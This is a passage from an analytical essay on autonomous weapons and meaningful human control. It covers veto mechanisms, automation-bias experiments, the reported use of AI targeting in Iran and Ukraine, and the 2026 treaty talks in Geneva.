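The army might also send the weapon to more difficult places. Burgoon's essay shows how limits programmed into a weapon can become an argument for using it more widely. He expects the first autonomous weapons to guard areas closed to civilians, such as the Korean demilitarised zone. He then imagines them accompanying soldiers and breaking down doors in cities. He calls protecting civilians there "actually rather straightforward" and proposes algorithms to do it. He argues that once these limits are in place, commanders have a duty to use the weapons wherever feasible, to protect their own troops. One essay doesn't show that armies think this way, but a commander who wanted to use such a weapon in a city would find the argument useful.

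Designers could make the weapon refer hard cases to a human. Sparrow objects that recognising a hard moral case takes as much moral understanding as resolving it. This goes too far, because a smoke alarm can signal a possible fire without being able to distinguish it from burnt toast. A weapon could likewise stop whenever it detected something unfamiliar. But the alarm works because it goes off too often, and an army might not tolerate a weapon that stopped too often. The weapon would also fail to alert a human if it misclassified something with high confidence.

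A cautious army could decide where to use the weapon as if it had no veto, and then install the veto anyway. If the veto worked well enough to make the weapon safer than soldiers in a city, the army would give up some benefits by not using it there. To gain those benefits, it would have to test the weapon in a city with the veto switched on and count the wrongful attacks that the veto failed to stop.

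Commanders would also benefit from a list of what the veto does not check. For the ethical governor, the list would include whether a launcher has any rockets, so a commander would at least know that she had to find this out herself.

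## What human judgement remains before, during and after activation

A commander may know that a weapon can't tell whether a launcher has any rockets. Knowing this helps only if she can find out for herself and can still prevent the attack. Diplomats and campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons, but governments have not agreed what the phrase means. It appears in the title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November treaty talks in Geneva. Here, a person has meaningful human control over an attack if she can learn the facts that bear on whether it should happen and can act on them in time to change what happens.

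Knowledge of the situation and the power to change what the weapon does are of little use without each other. An engineer writing a target profile could exclude trucks altogether, but he has never heard of the village where the weapon will be used. An analyst watching that village may see families come home, but she can't act on it if the weapon's radio link is down. If she can reach an officer who is able to recall the weapon, together they have control.

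### Six points at which people can judge

| Point | What a person can know | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the target profile | Which kinds of object the army wants to hit, and what else looks like them | Every later attack that uses the profile |
| Setting the threshold | How often the software erred in tests | The balance between missed targets and false alarms |
| Choosing the area and duration | Who is usually there, and what observers see before launch | How many people and objects the weapon could mistake for a target |
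| Approving a recommendation | This target, as far as the screen and the time allow | Whether this attack goes ahead |
| Stopping an attack | What the sensors show in the last seconds | Whether the weapon strikes, if the order arrives in time |
| Reviewing it afterwards | Who died, if someone investigates | Only later attacks |

The choice of area and duration can matter more than the threshold. Suppose that in the district around the village, a weapon's sensors detect one civilian truck per square kilometre per hour, and the software misclassifies one in 50 of them as a launcher. A group of weapons that searches two square kilometres for half an hour will detect about one civilian truck and make an expected 0.02 false matches. With the same profile and threshold, a group that searches 50 square kilometres for six hours will detect about 300 civilian trucks and make about six false matches.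 An observer could also watch two square kilometres before the launch and notice the two houses, which would be much harder in an area 25 times as large.

An autonomous weapon has no approval step, so after activation a person can only intervene by stopping it. Suppose a loitering munition takes eight seconds from matching a target to hitting it. Its supervisor needs three seconds to notice the alert and four to look at the picture, and her order to abort takes two more to reach the munition. She is a second too late, even with only one munition to supervise. If the enemy jams the radio link, she can't stop it.

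A review after the attack can establish more than anyone knew beforehand, including whether the truck carried a launcher and who was in the houses. It comes too late for the people who died, but someone can use the findings to correct the profile or raise the threshold before the next attack.

The people overseeing an attack in a village tend to learn most about it shortly before the strike, when little time is left to change it. A commander attacking warships in open sea may know nearly everything that matters before the launch, so she can have meaningful control at activation without approving each strike.

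In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think that "control" is the wrong aim for advanced systems, because it assumes a simple machine and a person who controls its every move. They prefer "command", modelled on the way many Western armies say they lead soldiers. The commander explains the result she wants and how much risk is acceptable, then trusts her subordinates to work out the details. But she trusts a lieutenant partly because he can radio back to say there are families next to the launcher, or realise without asking that she would not want it destroyed if that meant killing them. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several principles of this style of command only in some contexts. Until a weapon can recognise when its orders no longer serve their purpose, a commander who gives it more freedom is mostly relying on what she knew at launch.

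### American targeting software in the war against Iran

In the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, people still made the formal decisions, but software prepared many of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) summarises Bloomberg reporting that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively. Maven combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help find and identify targets. It reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

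Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier study of an American army corps, in which about 20 people using Maven performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of those staff presumably passed messages and copied coordinates, which software can do without any loss of judgement. Others may have asked difficult questions about a target, and a smaller team has fewer people to do that.

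The speed doesn't show that officers judged badly. If software cuts the time spent gathering pictures from five hours to five minutes, an officer can still spend half an hour deciding. But suppose ten officers, each working ten hours a day, go from considering 200 targets a day to 2,000 because of the software. The time available for each target falls from 30 minutes to three. Whether Maven left time for judgement in Iran therefore depends on how commanders used the time it saved, which the reported speeds and target numbers don't show.

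### Experiments on following automated advice

Even with enough time, a person may simply accept the software's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that deserves more trust.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in an experiment with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made its advice right or wrong at random.

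Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, barely better than chance. Many of them therefore had good reason to listen to an adviser, and changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

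In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer after wrong AI advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the others. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing.

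Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain this encouraging result, though they say they can't prove it. They also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 per cent of trials. Those figures may be too high, because the count seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change. The civilian figure is based on 1,592 trials, close to the 1,560 easier trials in which civilians should have received AI advice of any kind (702 × 5 × 4/9).

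Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected the result. Their account contradicts the official inquiry, which found that Aegis could not identify aircraft types, though the crew did disregard correct altitude data.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Participants played a simulated drone operator and saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember how it had been marked. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

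| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against the first answer when deciding whether to fire | 61.9% | 66.7% |

A humanlike robot had only slightly more influence on participants than a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the task seriously. However, they were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task did not resemble real military targeting.

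Deferring to an adviser can be reasonable. Suppose an analyst is right 72 per cent of the time, the software is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when she is right and the software is wrong (0.72 × 0.10 = 0.072) or when she is wrong and it is right (0.28 × 0.90 = 0.252). The software is then right in about 78 per cent of their disagreements, so she should usually defer to it. If its advice is random, she is right in 72 per cent of their disagreements and should never defer. Holbrook's participants could not find out which kind of adviser they had, because nobody told them which of their answers were correct. An analyst whose army does not investigate its strikes is in much the same position.

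A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen the software correctly identify 500 trucks in the desert may not look very closely at its first mistake in a village.

Advice can also change moral judgements, where there is no correct answer to check against. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose between five ways of sacrificing soldiers or civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which here meant sacrificing all the civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their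 original choice.

Almost the same proportion of cadets changed their choice after the robot's first advice (20 of 41) as after the human's (10 of 21), which suggests that the difficulty lies in advice generally. But no group answered a second time without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. Software can also influence more people than one human adviser can, because an army can give the same software to every headquarters.

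Research outside the military suggests what can make deference worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which describes an experiment with AI advice on medical images, reports that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, on matching photographs of faces, reports that performance fell steeply when the AI's advice was wrong. It also cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide before seeing the AI's answer.

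Deciding first can't be a complete remedy, because Holbrook's participants did that and still changed their answers most times the AI disagreed with them. It may work better if the analyst has to write down her reasons before she sees the score, so that she can compare the two. Holbrook and colleagues suggest testing a required period of deliberation, or showing the AI's advice only when someone asks for it.

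Training and screen design help only if the army's procedures let people use their judgement. Kahn and colleagues note that if the rules require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error comes from the leadership and can occur without any individual being biased. They also think early reports that reviews lasted only seconds when Israel used Lavender were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. Even on that account, the important judgement was the commanders' choice of how much doubt to allow.

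### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

Two reported attacks in Ukraine seem to have gone ahead without anyone approving the final target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article that argues for a treaty, describes the first, a Ukrainian test about two years before the article. Ten drones flew into a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two Russian soldiers, who were probably the first people to die in a fully autonomous drone attack. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

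The main evidence given for the software's role is thus a remark by a man who makes such drones, and it sounds more like advertising than a test result. If it is accurate, the last judgement anyone made was the choice of area and moment. At the front line, the people who made that choice may have had good reason to expect only enemy soldiers in the field. But they could not have known whether one of those soldiers would be wounded or trying to surrender when the drones arrived, and a weapon that kills everything in an area would kill him too.

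The second attack killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times investigated it, and the magazine Outlook India summarised the findings. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and found a small Nvidia computer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that forensic analysis showed the drone had no link to an operator during the flight.

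The investigators inferred that the software used visual recognition to choose its target, which they believed was the station's propane tanks. This is plausible, because a drone with no operator needs some way to steer and the computer they found is suited to recognising images. But the investigators were on one side of the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed their account.

The published accounts also differ on how much people decided. According to Outlook India, operators directed the drone towards the petrol station and AI then selected the specific object. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks there, so they chose a category of target but no particular victim. He also says the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, a flying error may have killed them, regardless of what the software had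 recognised.

On either account, a person chose to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, where anyone would expect to find civilians. An operator watching through a camera might have seen people sheltering there and turned the weapon away, so removing the link took away a real chance to save them. But whoever picked the place still bore much of the responsibility for judging the risk, and saying that a machine decided to kill three people would leave that person out.

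### How much human judgement governments require

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Both bans fit the two conditions for control. If nobody can predict what a weapon will attack, its user can't know enough to judge the attack when she launches it. If the weapon targets people, the facts that matter can change in a second, as when a soldier drops his rifle, whereas a warship remains a warship throughout a mission. The ban on targeting people would still allow some weapons that kill them. A weapon designed to attack rocket launchers would only be restricted, even though it would also kill the driver and perhaps people living nearby.

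The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". A US government paper of 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. On this view, people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they needn't control it manually. Some flexibility is sensible, since a ship's defence against missiles and a drone above a village need different arrangements. But almost any arrangement could count as appropriate unless someone also specifies what the commander must know about the place before activating the weapon.

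British defence officials have considered dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are debating similar changes. In Ukraine, drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators.

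The official's argument has some force when waiting for approval would lose the engagement, such as against a swarm of incoming drones, but it is much weaker when the target is a truck that will still be there in an hour. An enemy who ignores the rules may act faster, but that doesn't help a British weapon tell a launcher from drilling gear. A senior American special operations officer, also quoted by Semafor, said that troops must be careful that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". Overton has raised concerns about human control under Britain's plans for automated targeting.

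Other governments' descriptions of their positions are hard to check from outside. Outlook India reports that China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that relevant weapons must remain under human control. The Israeli army also says that people make every targeting decision. India would regulate the use and effects of these weapons without a blanket ban on military AI. Ukraine's defence ministry says that with its new interceptor drones, an operator selects the incoming drone and gives the order to engage, and the system does the rest. The Ukrainian statement is the most informative of these because it identifies what the operator decides and when the machine takes over.

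### The treaty talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In September 2026 a group of governmental experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

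By 2025, according to Hepworth and colleagues, the experts had moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording is close to United States policy, which may make it easier for the United States to accept, but it has the same weakness. A draft from May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues quote, would also have told states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This would at least have addressed the risk that a person approves an attack without really judging it.

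Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the experts' latest report, which covers human control before and during deployment, is a good start but has two gaps. Once a drone loses its link, only the decisions made before launch remain, and the people who made them never saw the actual target. The report also gives no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons. The first gap matters more for human judgement, because a rule requiring control during an attack is of little use if an army may launch a weapon into an area where it expects to lose contact. One solution would be to require commanders to treat the launch as their last chance to judge, and to send such weapons only where they already know enough to make that judgement.

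In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The convention's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. It gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) reports that 128 countries joined in the final agreement, and names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of making the result binding.

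The existing law of war applies to these weapons, as states that oppose new binding rules generally argue. But it doesn't specify how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover, or whether someone must be able to call it back. A new treaty wouldn't stop a government that breaks existing ones, but it could set rules on all three, and inspectors could check compliance with some of them more easily than they could check what a commander was thinking.

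Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council in a statement whose title calls for keeping every weapon and method of war within the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as another forum. Supporters would not need consensus there, so they could agree on a treaty sooner, but perhaps without the states furthest ahead in building the weapons.
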